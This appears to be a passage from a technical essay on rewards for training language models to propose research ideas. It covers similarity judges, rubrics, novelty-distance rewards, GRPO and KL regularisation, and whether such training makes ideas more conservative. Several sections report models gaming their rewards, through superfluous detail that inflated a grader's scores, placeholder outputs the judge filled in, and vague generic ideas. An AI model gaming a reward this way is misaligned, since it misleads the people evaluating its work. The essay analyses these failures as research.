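Crowding matters less when all systems receive the same prompts. The two systems in HindSight worked on the same ten topics, and the systems Wang and colleagues tested had the same research questions, so no system could choose a busier field. A system could still gain by choosing a popular technique within the field. For the long-passage question, a proposal to train the model with reinforcement learning might have more close matches among recent papers than the separate-reading idea, regardless of which would work better. The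 advantage would be much larger if systems could choose their own topics.

### Replacing similarity with a rubric

Since more references can't cover ideas that nobody published, some researchers have stopped requiring a match. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) still starts from published papers but scores plans against requirements extracted from them. For each paper, a language model writes a research goal and fifteen requirements for a valid plan, and a second model keeps the best ten requirements. A third model, the grader, checks a new plan against each requirement and against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. A requirement counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan violates none of the guidelines. The score is the share of requirements satisfied.

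How much this helps a valid alternative depends on the items. In one of their examples, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools, based on what happens when the models use the tools. Some of the ten items follow directly from the goal, such as the requirements that the method be automatic and work for many tools. Others require features of the paper's own solution: trial and error that imitates how people learn to use a tool, varied exploration, and a rule that stops the editing by comparing successive versions.

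Suppose a plan instead collects failed tool calls from ordinary use and rewrites the passages that caused them. The plan could work and would meet the stated goal, but it has no trial-and-error phase, no exploration and perhaps no such stopping rule. It could satisfy seven of the rubric's ten items, while a similarity judge might give it a 3 or 4 out of 10 for sharing only the topic. The rubric reduces the false negative but doesn't remove it, because the plan still loses points on items that only the published method needs.

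The machine-learning experts Goel and colleagues consulted considered 84% of the items at least necessary for a good plan, so a good plan could ignore one or two items in ten. The experts may also have accepted some items because those items fit the obvious solution. A stricter test would be to write several sound plans for the same goal and see which items those plans fail to satisfy.

The grader also reads a *reference solution*, a model's summary of how the paper solved the problem, which could lead it to favour similar plans. But the rubric clearly measures more than similarity. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded the reference solutions, they satisfied only 24.1% of the items, whereas plans from a small model, Qwen3-4B, satisfied 29.7% after training on rubric scores. On a pure similarity score, the reference would have come first by definition. Goel and colleagues attribute the low figure to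 the summaries being vague and leaving out many details. A low rubric score can therefore result from missing detail, not only from a bad idea.

Twenty-five experts compared a larger model's plans from before and after training on these scores, covering 100 research goals with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of the comparisons and found it sounder in 72.5%. But the plans had also become more complicated as well as more thorough, and the experts considered the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36.4% of the comparisons and clearer to carry out in only 43.7%.

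The complexity fits a known weakness of checklists, which is that a longer plan is more likely to touch on every item. Goel and colleagues therefore limited plans to 750 words. Even so, the training grader's scores kept rising after about 120 steps, while a stronger grader's scores no longer rose with them. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the training grader's scores, and Goel and colleagues used an earlier version of the model for their main results. A checklist thus replaces the false negative with a false positive, a high score for a plan that covers every item but is needlessly complicated or impractical.

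Much of the benefit may not require a paper. Training the small model with only the seven general guidelines raised its score from 12.0% to 20.9%, about half of the full gain. And the comparison favours training with the paper-specific items, because the final test uses them too.

### Rewarding distance from earlier work

Another approach uses the similarity score to reward ideas for being unlike existing papers. An early version, *SciMON* (2023), compares each draft idea with the twenty most similar ideas in its collection. If any similarity exceeds 0.6, it instructs the model to revise the draft to be more novel. The model's parameters do not change.

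The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory made distance into a training reward in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025). For each question, an online search finds four related works. The reward depends on the average cosine similarity between the embedding of the idea, $e$, and the embeddings of these works, $w_1, \dots, w_4$:

$$D = 10 \left( 1 - \frac{1}{4} \sum_{j=1}^{4} \cos(e, w_j) \right) .$$

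An idea earns a reward of 1 if $D$ is above 5, meaning that its average similarity to the four works is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The model earns a separate reward for following the required format, but neither reward depends on whether the idea could work.

The random-position idea no longer loses points for differing from a published paper. The repeated-vote idea cannot reduce any mistakes, but it could still earn the full reward if the search returned papers on long inputs and none on voting. A sound improvement to the reordering idea could get nothing because it stays close to earlier work, so the reward also creates new false negatives.

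The average can also reward a copy as novel. An idea that copies one of the four works has a similarity of 1 with it, but if its similarity to each of the other three is 0.3, the average is 0.475 and $D$ is 5.25, which earns the reward. SciMON avoids this by checking each earlier idea separately.

Training the language model Qwen3-8B with this reward raised its average novelty score from 49.36 to 62.06. The reward was for distance, so the rise shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the ideas improved. In the researchers' example, the task is to predict the three-dimensional structure of RNA. Before training, the model proposed combining a map of which parts touch with an established energy function. Afterwards, it proposed a transformer with two branches, a physics engine that can take part in training, and a module for estimating uncertainty. The second proposal is more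 detailed and sounds more ambitious, but nobody tested either. The researchers warn that optimising for novelty alone risks "ungrounded or implausible ideas" and suggest adding a reward for rigour or feasibility.

That is a sensible correction, but whether it works depends on how one measures feasibility. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* measures it partly by comparing an idea's steps with a standard sequence that experts wrote for each research direction, and treats low similarity as a sign that the idea is infeasible. A reward based on this measure would again penalize valid alternatives, since they may well need different steps.

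### Asking a model whether the idea is good

The most direct option is to ask a language model to rate the idea without any reference. The model then judges a valid alternative on its merits, as far as it can recognise them. Kong and colleagues report that even the strongest models fail to judge novelty reliably. This leads to false positives, where the model gives high ratings to ideas that look good on paper but are unsound or not very useful.

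Jiang's results seem to show this error directly. For the system with retrieval, ideas that the judge rated as more novel tended to get lower HindSight scores (correlation −0.29). The scores also correlated negatively with expected impact (−0.22), but positively with feasibility (0.25). Jiang takes this as evidence that the judge overrates ideas that merely sound novel.

However, the pattern has another explanation. A truly novel idea is less likely to have a close match among later papers, so even a perfect judge of novelty could produce a negative correlation. The correlation is also modest, and it was weaker (−0.14) and not statistically significant for the system without retrieval. Looking only at ideas that had a match would help separate the two explanations, because a missing match could no longer lower the score.

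Some of Jiang's cases are more persuasive than the correlation. The judge gave 7.33, a score in the lower half, to an idea for making image generators more efficient through a cascade of models, but the idea closely resembled a later paper with 53 citations. The judge apparently marked it down for being incremental, although other researchers found the direction worth pursuing. Thirty-six of the 200 ideas had both a high HindSight score and a below-median rating. A judge without a reference can therefore produce false negatives too, and modest, specific ideas seem to be at risk.

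The test by Ho and colleagues, which didn't penalise ideas for lacking a published match, provides better evidence that such judges are too generous. Models under standard instructions accepted most of the unsound proposals. The problem also extends to comparisons between plans. When Goel and colleagues had three leading models judge plans under the guidelines their experts had used, the models' majority agreed with the experts' majority at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.297.

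Translation researchers improved on BLEU partly by training metrics on human ratings, and researchers can do the same for ideas. Kong and colleagues describe Spark, a system whose judge learned to estimate creativity from 600,000 peer reviews. Such a judge can give credit to an idea that doesn't resemble any single reference. But the reviews cover papers that people chose to write and submit, usually with results, so the judge has the least evidence about ideas unlike any that reviewers saw.

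## The argument that a similarity reward favours conservative ideas

A benchmark that undervalues valid alternatives does not change the models it tests, but a similarity reward does, because every training step makes highly rated ideas more likely. Such training might therefore make a model's ideas more conservative, and Salimi and colleagues list a version of this worry among the limitations of their own reward. But "conservative" can mean at least four things, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

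### Four meanings of "conservative"

| Meaning | What one would measure |
|---|---|
| Close to the reference | Similarity to the published idea behind the prompt |
| Close to prior work | Similarity to papers that appeared before the reference |
| Close to the mainstream | How common the idea is among those that researchers in the field would propose |
| Low variety | How few distinct ideas the model produces when it answers one prompt many times |

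Low variety, closeness to prior work and being mainstream don't always occur together. A model that gives the same outlandish answer every time has low variety but is far from the mainstream, while one that picks at random from ten textbook methods has more variety even though all its ideas are close to prior work. An idea can also be mainstream before any paper contains it. When a powerful new technique appears, dozens of groups may see the same application, so the first paper about it is new but unsurprising. The novelty reward in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* depends on distance from earlier papers and uses no reference idea, so closeness to prior work can be measured separately.

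The argument has three premises. First, the model cannot see the reference, so it does best by guessing what researchers probably published. Second, training makes the model produce higher-rated guesses more often. Third, the published ideas it has to guess are a selection that leans towards accepted work.

### Guessing which idea researchers published

When the model writes an idea, it has read only the prompt. Let $q_j$ be the probability, given the prompt, that the published idea is $y_j$. The expected reward of a proposal $y$ is then

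$$\bar r(y) = \sum_j q_j \, s(y, y_j) ,$$

where $s$ is the judge's rating. Each training prompt has one fixed reference, so a model could in principle memorise the answers. But He-Yueya and colleagues trained for 400 steps with 64 prompts each, which covers their 10,335 examples only about two and a half times. The model is more likely to learn which ideas tend to follow from which kinds of prompt, and $q$ describes this tendency.

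Suppose four sound ideas answer a prompt, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being the published one. The judge gives an idea 1 if it matches the published one and 0 otherwise.

| Strategy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always propose the first idea | 0.40 |
| Propose each idea as often as it gets published | $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30$ |
| Propose all four equally often | 0.25 |

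The expected reward of any mixture is a weighted average of the four probabilities, so no mixture can beat the first idea alone. This would hold even if the first idea had a probability of 0.26 and the other three had slightly less. The probabilities also don't measure quality, so the fourth idea could be the best.

Graded ratings can reward vagueness. Suppose the four ideas are equally likely to be the published one, and a specific proposal is rated 10 if it matches the published idea and 3 otherwise. Its average rating is $(10 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 4.75$. A vague blend of all four might be rated 5 whichever idea was published, so its average is higher although it can never get a high rating. If the judge lowers the blend's rating to 4, the specific proposal has the higher average, which is a good reason for the rule in GIANTS that marks down generalised statements.

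That rule is not always enough. A specific idea with probability $p$ scores $3 + 7p$ on average, so it beats a blend rated 4 only if $p$ is above one seventh. With eight equally likely ideas, a specific idea averages 3.875, and the vague blend scores higher again. The value of $p$ depends on how much the prompt reveals. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) points out that existing benchmarks supply hints such as keywords or parent papers without measuring how much information they contain.

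The shape of the judge's scale also affects which idea scores higher. If training used the squares of the ratings, the specific proposal from the four-idea example would average 31.75 and a blend rated 5 would get 25, so the specific proposal would win with the judge's instructions unchanged. A yes-or-no reward favours specific proposals most strongly, because a blend gets nothing unless the judge accepts it as a match. Salimi and colleagues nevertheless saw overly vague and generic ideas among the tricks in their model's output while they were still improving the judge.

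The same arithmetic appears in *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, in which a model writes many answers and the system picks the one with the highest average similarity to all of them. In *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) give the example of a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt asks for either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. The standard method picks an answer that contains some of each, because it resembles both groups of answers. When Eikema and colleagues changed the similarity score to take account of the two formats, the method chose a proper email. The method in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) constructs a best compromise, which may not match any answer the model wrote. The parallel with training is imperfect because these methods average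 over the model's own answers, not over published ideas.

The model therefore scores best by proposing the most likely specific idea if the scale is steep, or a blend if it is flat. Spreading its proposals over the four ideas doesn't raise its expected score in either case.

### A single reference without this incentive

The incentive comes from the way the reward counts matches. Wen and colleagues also compare a model with one published idea at a time, but their score does favour spreading. The model can submit several candidate ideas with a probability for each. If the judge's verdicts are certain, the cost in bits is

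$$-\log_2 (\text{total probability on the candidates that match}) .$$

In the example with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a model that assigns all its probability to the first idea receives no penalty when it is right, but an infinite penalty in the other 60% of cases. Giving each idea its true probability results in an average penalty of 1.85 bits, the lowest possible. In the full procedure, answers to multiple-choice questions that narrow down the idea also add to the penalty. Wen and colleagues use the score to evaluate models, not to train them.

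Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference texts, also uses a logarithmic score. This score heavily penalises a model for giving a reference almost no probability, so it encourages the model to cover all the common kinds of answer. Reinforcement learning can settle on one kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this contrast in general terms. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the Future Alignment Score, use supervised fine-tuning because they cannot differentiate that score directly. He-Yueya and colleagues tried both kinds of training. The argument about guessing applies to their similarity reward but not, in this form, to supervised training on the same papers.

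### From ratings to training pressure

GIANTS, by He-Yueya and colleagues, trains with GRPO, which compares each idea with the others in a group of eight. The group below is invented, but its ratings are plausible on the paper's scale. The separate-reading idea, in which the model reads each passage on its own, and the random-position idea are both sound.

| Ideas in the group | Rating | Advantage |
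|---|---|---|
| The random-position idea in two wordings, the separate-reading idea and the repeated-vote idea | 3 each | −0.63 |
| Three vague suggestions to "organise the input better" | 4 each | 0 |
| The measured-position idea | 8 | +2.53 |

The average rating is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so a rating of 3 gives an advantage of $(3-4)/1.58 = -0.63$. Some implementations divide by $n-1$ when they compute the standard deviation, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, which changes the advantages to −0.59, 0 and +2.37. Either way, the update discourages three sound proposals as strongly as the repeated-vote idea, which cannot work. It does not discourage the vague suggestions, because their advantage is 0.

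An idea's advantage depends on the rest of its group. Suppose the measured-position idea had been replaced by another proposal that received a 3. The vague suggestions would then be the highest-rated in the group, with an advantage of +1.29, and the other five ideas would get −0.77. A one-point difference matters this much because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small when the ratings are close together. Salimi and colleagues use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out this division (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). Without it, the vague suggestions would get +0.63, compared with +4 for the measured-position idea in the first group.

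With a yes-or-no reward and one match among eight ideas, GRPO gives the match an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. A group without a match provides no learning signal, because implementations such as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) set all advantages to zero when the rewards are equal. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards such groups and samples other prompts instead.

When no idea in a group matches the reference, sound alternatives are not penalised, but the group also provides no training signal. If 30% of the model's ideas match a predictable reference, a group of eight contains at least one match 94% of the time. If only one idea in a thousand matches a surprising reference, a group contains a match 0.8% of the time. Although a rare match gets a large advantage, most of the training signal still comes from references that the model's ideas already match fairly often.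 A graded reward weakens this effect because near misses also receive different ratings.

One could add a diversity reward so that groups with equal ratings still produce an update. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) combines such a reward with one for accuracy. For research ideas, however, a diversity reward would also reward unsound ideas, as the novelty reward does.

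What happens over many training steps is the subject of Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model proposes idea $i$, and $a_i$ is the idea's reward minus the model's average reward, they derive

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j .$$

Suppose a model already proposes the four ideas with the correct frequencies of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its average reward is 0.30, so the values of $a$ are 0.10, 0, −0.10 and −0.20, and the products $p\,a$ are 0.04, 0, −0.02 and −0.02. The first idea immediately becomes more likely relative to the others, and its probability in the formula grows as the model proposes it more often. Training therefore moves the model away from the correct frequencies.

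Sinha and colleagues argue that this happens even between ideas with equal rewards, since the more frequent one gets the larger update. But if every idea had the same reward, every $a$ would be zero and nothing would change, so the effect requires some ideas with lower rewards. The derivation also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each idea separately, which is not how a language model works.

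The proposed remedy is to divide each reward by how often the same outcome occurs in the group. In the example, this would make the right frequencies stable. To use it for research ideas, a judge would first have to decide which of the eight proposals express the same idea.

### How an idea becomes a reference

The probabilities $q_j$ describe what ends up in the dataset. Only published ideas can become references, and most dataset builders then filter these further. He-Yueya and colleagues favour highly cited papers, treating citations as a proxy for quality. Salimi and colleagues start from papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences and keep roughly the top half by review score. They also remove surveys and papers mainly about evaluation, so a proposal for a new benchmark has almost no references to match.

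The same preference appears in work that doesn't train models with a similarity reward. Wen and colleagues use papers that ranked first on Hugging Face Daily Papers, a daily list of new work. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) trains a model with a reward for expected impact and evaluates the model's ideas against references weighted by citations.

Suppose two ideas are equally good and equally many groups work on each. The first concerns a popular topic, so 40% of the projects on it produce a paper that enters the dataset, compared with 10% for the second. The first idea then accounts for 80% of the references and the second for 20%. This selection reduces the second idea's share without eliminating it, but a model that maximises its matches will propose the first idea every time.

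Accepted papers can be unconventional. Reviewers reject papers for being incremental, and some highly cited papers started something new. Selecting by review scores and citations therefore favours ideas that the field came to value, including some that looked odd when they appeared. Showing that the references are conservative would require comparing them with rejected and uncited papers on the same questions.

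### New ideas can still be predictable

A similarity reward does not favour copying, because the reference was new when it was published. A model that recovers it from earlier material has proposed something that did not exist in that material. This answers the simplest version of the worry, that the model learns to repeat old papers.

This reply is correct, but the reward is still highest for the new ideas that are easiest to guess. Suppose that for a certain kind of prompt, half of the published ideas are the obvious next step. The other half are surprising and spread evenly over fifty possibilities, each with a probability of 1%. Always proposing the obvious step gets an average reward of 0.50, while always proposing the best surprising idea gets 0.01. A model trained to the optimum would never propose a surprising idea, even though half of its references were surprising.

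The obvious step is often close to prior work, such as applying a known method to a new kind of data. But once a new kind of model clearly outperforms an old one, the obvious step may be a large departure, such as abandoning a whole line of methods.

References vary across prompts, so a model can't score well by giving the same answer to everything. An idea about the order of passages won't match a paper on protein folding. The reward could even make the model's answers depend more on the prompt, and so differ more from one prompt to another. Variety across prompts can therefore grow while variety within a prompt shrinks, and a benchmark that collects one idea per prompt would show only the growth. When a prompt reveals little, however, the model may fall back on ideas that fit many questions, such as adding a search step to whatever system the question mentions.

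### How much regularisation helps

Training procedures often include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gave to idea $y$, the best possible trained model is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \, e^{\bar r(y)/\beta} .$$

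*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this formula that regularisation prevents collapse, because every option the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but the probability can be tiny. The table applies the formula to the four ideas with expected rewards of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for a model that initially proposes them equally often.

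| Weight $\beta$ | First idea | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. He-Yueya and colleagues set the weight to 0.001, which would make the first idea $e^{100}$ times as likely as the second.

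That number applies to the end point of unlimited training. GRPO also rescales the rewards, so the weight doesn't translate directly, and 400 small steps may leave the model far from the optimum. Early stopping could therefore preserve more variety than the penalty does.

Reversing the direction of the KL divergence doesn't solve the problem either, though many people expect it to preserve variety. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much probability the other options can keep in that case. For the four ideas and a weight of 0.001, the second, third and fourth ideas together can keep at most 0.75%.

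A stronger penalty does keep more variety, but *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it also lowers accuracy on the training task, which here would mean fewer matches. The penalty also keeps the trained model close to the starting model, so if the starting model hardly ever proposes the separate-reading idea, a stronger penalty won't make that idea more common.

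The formula keeps the original proportions among ideas with exactly the same reward. This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, but they analyse training without the penalty. Even with a penalty, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a loss of variety when $\beta$ is small, because a real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives, so that all good answers end up equally likely. This would work well if good answers could be identified from the reward, but a similarity reward gives a valid alternative a low score, so the method would never raise that alternative's reward.

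### Rewarding the best of several ideas

A reward that counts only the best of several ideas, as the matching score of AI Idea Bench does, could favour variety. If the model submits two ideas per prompt, submitting the first idea twice still scores 0.40, but submitting the first and the second scores 0.70. With four ideas, the model could cover all the possibilities and always score 1.

The gain is smaller if the model writes its two ideas independently. Its best strategy is then to propose the first idea 54% of the time, the second 38% and the third 8%, for an expected reward of 0.53. Even under this reward, the best strategy never includes the fourth and least likely idea unless the model gets more attempts.

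This is a good objection to the claim that any similarity reward reduces variety, but it doesn't apply to the rewards in GIANTS and *Debate as Reward*, which score each proposal separately. No idea in a GRPO group of eight is rewarded for covering a possibility that the other seven missed, even though the group may look like eight attempts at one target. Consistent with this, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that training on tasks with checkable answers often improves single attempts but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

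Like a larger collection of references, a best-of-several reward would do nothing for a sound idea that nobody publishes.

### Which of the four claims survives

The reward measures how similar the model's ideas are to the references, so it is unsurprising that the ideas move closer to them. This does not make the ideas conservative, since a reference can be unconventional.

The claim about low variety is the most defensible, if it refers to repeated answers to the same prompt. It requires weak regularisation, enough training and a reward that scores each proposal on its own. It holds however the references were selected, and whether the judge's scale favours the most likely specific idea or a blend of ideas.

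A weaker version of the claim about the mainstream holds. A similarity reward favours ideas that the field was most likely to publish next, and selecting references by reviews and citations further favours accepted topics. But this is the mainstream at the time of the reference, which may already have moved away from the papers in the prompt.

To conclude that a similarity reward favours ideas close to prior work, the argument needs a fourth premise, that easily guessed ideas are closer to earlier papers than other published ideas are. Researchers could test this without training anything, by checking whether the references that existing models recover more often are also more similar to the works they cite.

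## What training experiments show

If the argument about similarity rewards is right, a model trained with them should produce fewer distinct ideas per prompt and favour those its field was most likely to publish next. Several groups have trained models towards published ideas. Most measured how good the ideas became or how similar they were to published ones, and hardly any measured whether the ideas became more conservative.

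### Closer to the reference

He-Yueya and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on their insight task and called the result GIANTS-4B. The judge gemini-2.5-flash supplied the reward during training, and gemini-3-pro scored the final test. For comparison, they also trained two versions of Qwen3-4B by supervised fine-tuning, one on the reference insights alone and one on the insights plus gemini-3-pro's reasoning from the parent papers to each insight.

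| Model | Average similarity to the reference (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.75 |
| Supervised, insights only | 5.01 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 5.05 |
| GIANTS-4B (similarity reward) | 5.97 |

The similarity reward raised the average by 1.22 points, about four times as much as either kind of supervised training. The improvement was not limited to the Gemini judges' scores, since Qwen3-14B also ranked GIANTS-4B first, though by a smaller margin. The two PhD students who checked the judge's ratings also found GIANTS-4B's insights closer to the reference than the untrained model's in 89.7% of the pairs that were not ties. But an average of 5.97 means only partial overlap on the judge's scale.

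The training papers all came from language processing, but similarity rose in every field. It rose by 1.00 in language processing, 1.47 in robotics and 1.48 in quantitative biology. If the model had mainly learned which ideas tend to get published in language processing, the gain should have been largest there. It probably learned something more general, such as how to connect two papers through a concrete mechanism, or how the reference insights are usually worded. A general habit can still be conservative. For example, a model that always applies one parent paper's method to the other's problem would be predictable in any field.

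On 480 test examples, He-Yueya and colleagues let each model write several insights and counted only the best. GIANTS-4B stayed ahead of the untrained model however many insights they allowed. This is some evidence that training did not severely reduce the variety of its ideas. If GIANTS-4B had repeated one idea every time, extra attempts would have added little, and the untrained model could have caught up. But a model with a large lead on the first attempt could stay ahead even if its ideas had become more alike.

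### Narrower and better grounded

He-Yueya and colleagues also looked for signs that the ideas had improved. SciJudge-30B, a model that other researchers had trained to predict which of two abstracts will attract more citations, ranked GIANTS-4B's ideas above the untrained model's in 68% of comparisons. Two annotators rated 15 pairs of insights and found those from GIANTS-4B clearer but about equally complex to carry out. Neither result directly tests whether the ideas became more conservative. A clear idea can be conventional or original, and higher predicted citations could reflect a move towards popular topics as well as better ideas.

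One of their examples comes closer to the question. The two parent papers concern how language models reason:

- One finds that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers helps a model reach correct answers in fewer attempts, but doesn't let it solve problems that the untrained model could not solve with many attempts.
- The other adds a gate, a small learned filter, to the model's attention mechanism and finds that performance and training stability improve.

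In the untrained Qwen3-4B's idea, gates could let a model solve problems beyond the limit described in the first paper. In GIANTS-4B's idea, gates could help a model find correct answers in fewer attempts, without necessarily increasing the number of problems it can solve. He-Yueya and colleagues consider the untrained model's claim too ambitious and unsupported by the parent papers. They praise GIANTS-4B's idea for having "a narrower scope" and identifying a plausible interaction.

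Their reading is reasonable, since neither paper gives much reason to expect that a gate adds new abilities. But a hypothesis worth testing usually goes beyond its sources, and the bolder claim would be the more important discovery if it were true. If the bold idea had a 5% chance of working and would be worth 10 units, while the narrow one had a 40% chance and would be worth 1, the bold idea would have the higher expected value, at 0.5 against 0.4. With a 3% chance of working, its expected value would drop to 0.3, below that of the narrow idea. To tell whether a preference for the narrow idea reflects caution or the idea's quality, experts would have to estimate each idea's chance of working and its value if it did. Otherwise, someone would have to test both ideas by training models with and without gates, then counting how many problems each solves in one attempt and in many.

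In their other example, by contrast, the trained model took the greater risk. The parent papers are a study of very deep networks for reinforcement learning and a paper on *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The untrained model mostly restated the two papers. The trained model, GIANTS-4B, proposed that deep reinforcement-learning networks also use superposition, and that this could explain why they improve with depth. We can't tell which pattern is more common from two examples that He-Yueya and colleagues picked themselves.

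### An outside test of originality

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from a different group, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026). In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, they trained their own system to propose original research and used GIANTS-4B as a baseline. Each problem was the title of a US National Science Foundation grant. GPT-5.1 reconstructed a plausible original proposal from the grant's abstract, its reported outcomes and related papers. It then compared a model's proposal with this reconstruction, looked at the closest earlier paper to each, and judged which was more original.

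| Model | Judged more original than the reconstruction | Variety of research approaches | Variety of contribution types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 2.53% | 0.738 | 0.370 |
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 12.18% | 0.785 | 0.439 |
| GIANTS-4B | 35.57% | 0.773 | 0.347 |
| Their own system, 8B version | 56.32% | 0.943 | 0.425 |

GIANTS-4B did far better on originality than larger models that had no extra training. A model that had learned to stay close to earlier papers should have done badly, so the result is evidence against the worry that training teaches models to do this.

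However, Kargupta and colleagues didn't test Qwen3-4B, the model GIANTS-4B was made from, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the similarity training. The inputs also differed. GIANTS-4B needs two papers, so the researchers retrieved the two most relevant to the grant's title and abstract, whereas the untrained models saw only the title. Having two papers to combine may lead to more original ideas than a title does, with or without training. Giving Qwen3-4B the same two papers would separate the effect of the training from the effect of the input. The judge also agreed with human annotators on originality in only 72.4% of cases.

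Each of the two variety scores uses seven categories, so multiplying a score by seven gives the effective number of categories among a model's proposals. GIANTS-4B covers about 5.4 research approaches, compared with 5.2 for Qwen3-8B, and about 2.4 contribution types, compared with 2.6. These differences are small, and neither model is more varied on both scores.

More importantly, they describe variety across different grants. If the argument about similarity rewards is right, variety should fall among repeated answers to the same prompt, and this test would miss that.

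### Higher novelty, lower feasibility

Salimi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B with their yes-or-no similarity reward under conditions that should favour a loss of variety. They used no penalty for moving away from the starting model and passed over the training data fifteen times. They then collected 30 unsolved research questions from PhD candidates and asked experts to rate ideas from several systems without knowing which system had written them. These are the average ratings from 1 to 5:

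| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Supervised training on the references | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| Similarity reward, best of ten | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

Novelty rose and feasibility fell slightly after training with the similarity reward, the opposite of what should have happened if the reward had made the ideas more conventional. But the comparison isn't fair to the untrained model, which had a single attempt per question, while the trained model wrote ten ideas and selected the one it judged most novel. Salimi and colleagues introduced this selection to match the compute used by more elaborate systems. It mixes the effect of training with the effect of choosing for novelty when the trained model is compared with the untrained one. The ratings also come without margins of error.

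Separate ratings by a language model suggest that selection explains only part of the difference. On questions from ICLR 2024 papers, the average novelty rating was 3.77 before training. After training, it was 4.14 for a single attempt and 4.28 for the best of ten. Feasibility fell from 4.02 to 3.82 for a single attempt. The size of the novelty gain is uncertain because the ratings vary between evaluations. On the NeurIPS questions, the untrained model's novelty rating was 3.42 in the main evaluation and 3.88 in another.

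The choice of judge may also have inflated the novelty ratings. Salimi and colleagues used Qwen2.5 72B because its training data end before the papers in their dataset appeared, so it could not recognise them. But those data also lack ideas that became common later. A model trained on papers from 2024 and 2025 could propose the popular ideas of those years, and the judge would rate them as novel. The human experts would be less likely to make this mistake, which is a reason to trust their ratings more, despite the best-of-ten problem.

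The training method also seems to matter. When Salimi and colleagues replaced GRPO with PPO, an older method that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, novelty fell to 3.56, below the untrained model's score, and feasibility rose to 4.09. One would expect this pattern if the model's ideas had become more cautious. The ratings vary enough that the drop in novelty could be noise, but if it is real, the reward alone doesn't determine whether ideas become more or less conventional.

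The reward can also rise without the ideas getting closer to the references. The placeholder outputs described earlier earned the reward because the judge filled in the missing idea. A model that learned to produce only placeholders would lose all variety without imitating the references. Salimi and colleagues found the placeholders by reading the outputs, where they also found ideas that were far too long and ideas that were specific but irrelevant. Researchers studying variety would need to do the same check, or they could mistake the effect of a broken reward for conservatism.

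The trained model wrote ten ideas for each question, so the experiment had already produced the data for a simple test of variety. The test only required counting how many of the ten were really different and doing the same for the untrained model, but it wasn't run. The small gain from choosing the best of ten could mean that the ten ideas were much alike, or that the model is bad at recognising the most novel one.

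### Training on later papers without a reward

Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to raise their Future Alignment Score, which compares a proposal with later papers. They trained models on 2,823 proposals that a language model had reconstructed from 2024 papers. The score rose by 5.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, from 63.0 to 69.7 in the last case. Much of the largest model's gain came from training it to reason before each part of the proposal. Without reasoning in the training examples, it reached only 65.1.

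Three graduate students then compared 60 proposals from this model with 60 from published papers, written in the same format for the same questions. By majority vote, the model won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10. This is impressive for a 14-billion-parameter model, but 25 wins in 50 decided comparisons are compatible with a true win rate between 36% and 64%. The students were rarely unanimous. They also preferred the trained model's proposals to those of the same model without training, and were unanimous more often in that comparison.

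The students judged soundness, excitement and overall quality. A mainstream proposal can do well on all three, so their ratings are weak evidence about conservatism. Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent implement two of the trained model's high-scoring proposals. One selects among several styles of reasoning for each problem, and it raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH by 4.17%. The other merges several specialised models into one and removes more parameters in layers where the models conflict. Both modestly extend active lines of work, and the first clearly produced a gain, so a mainstream idea can still be worth pursuing.

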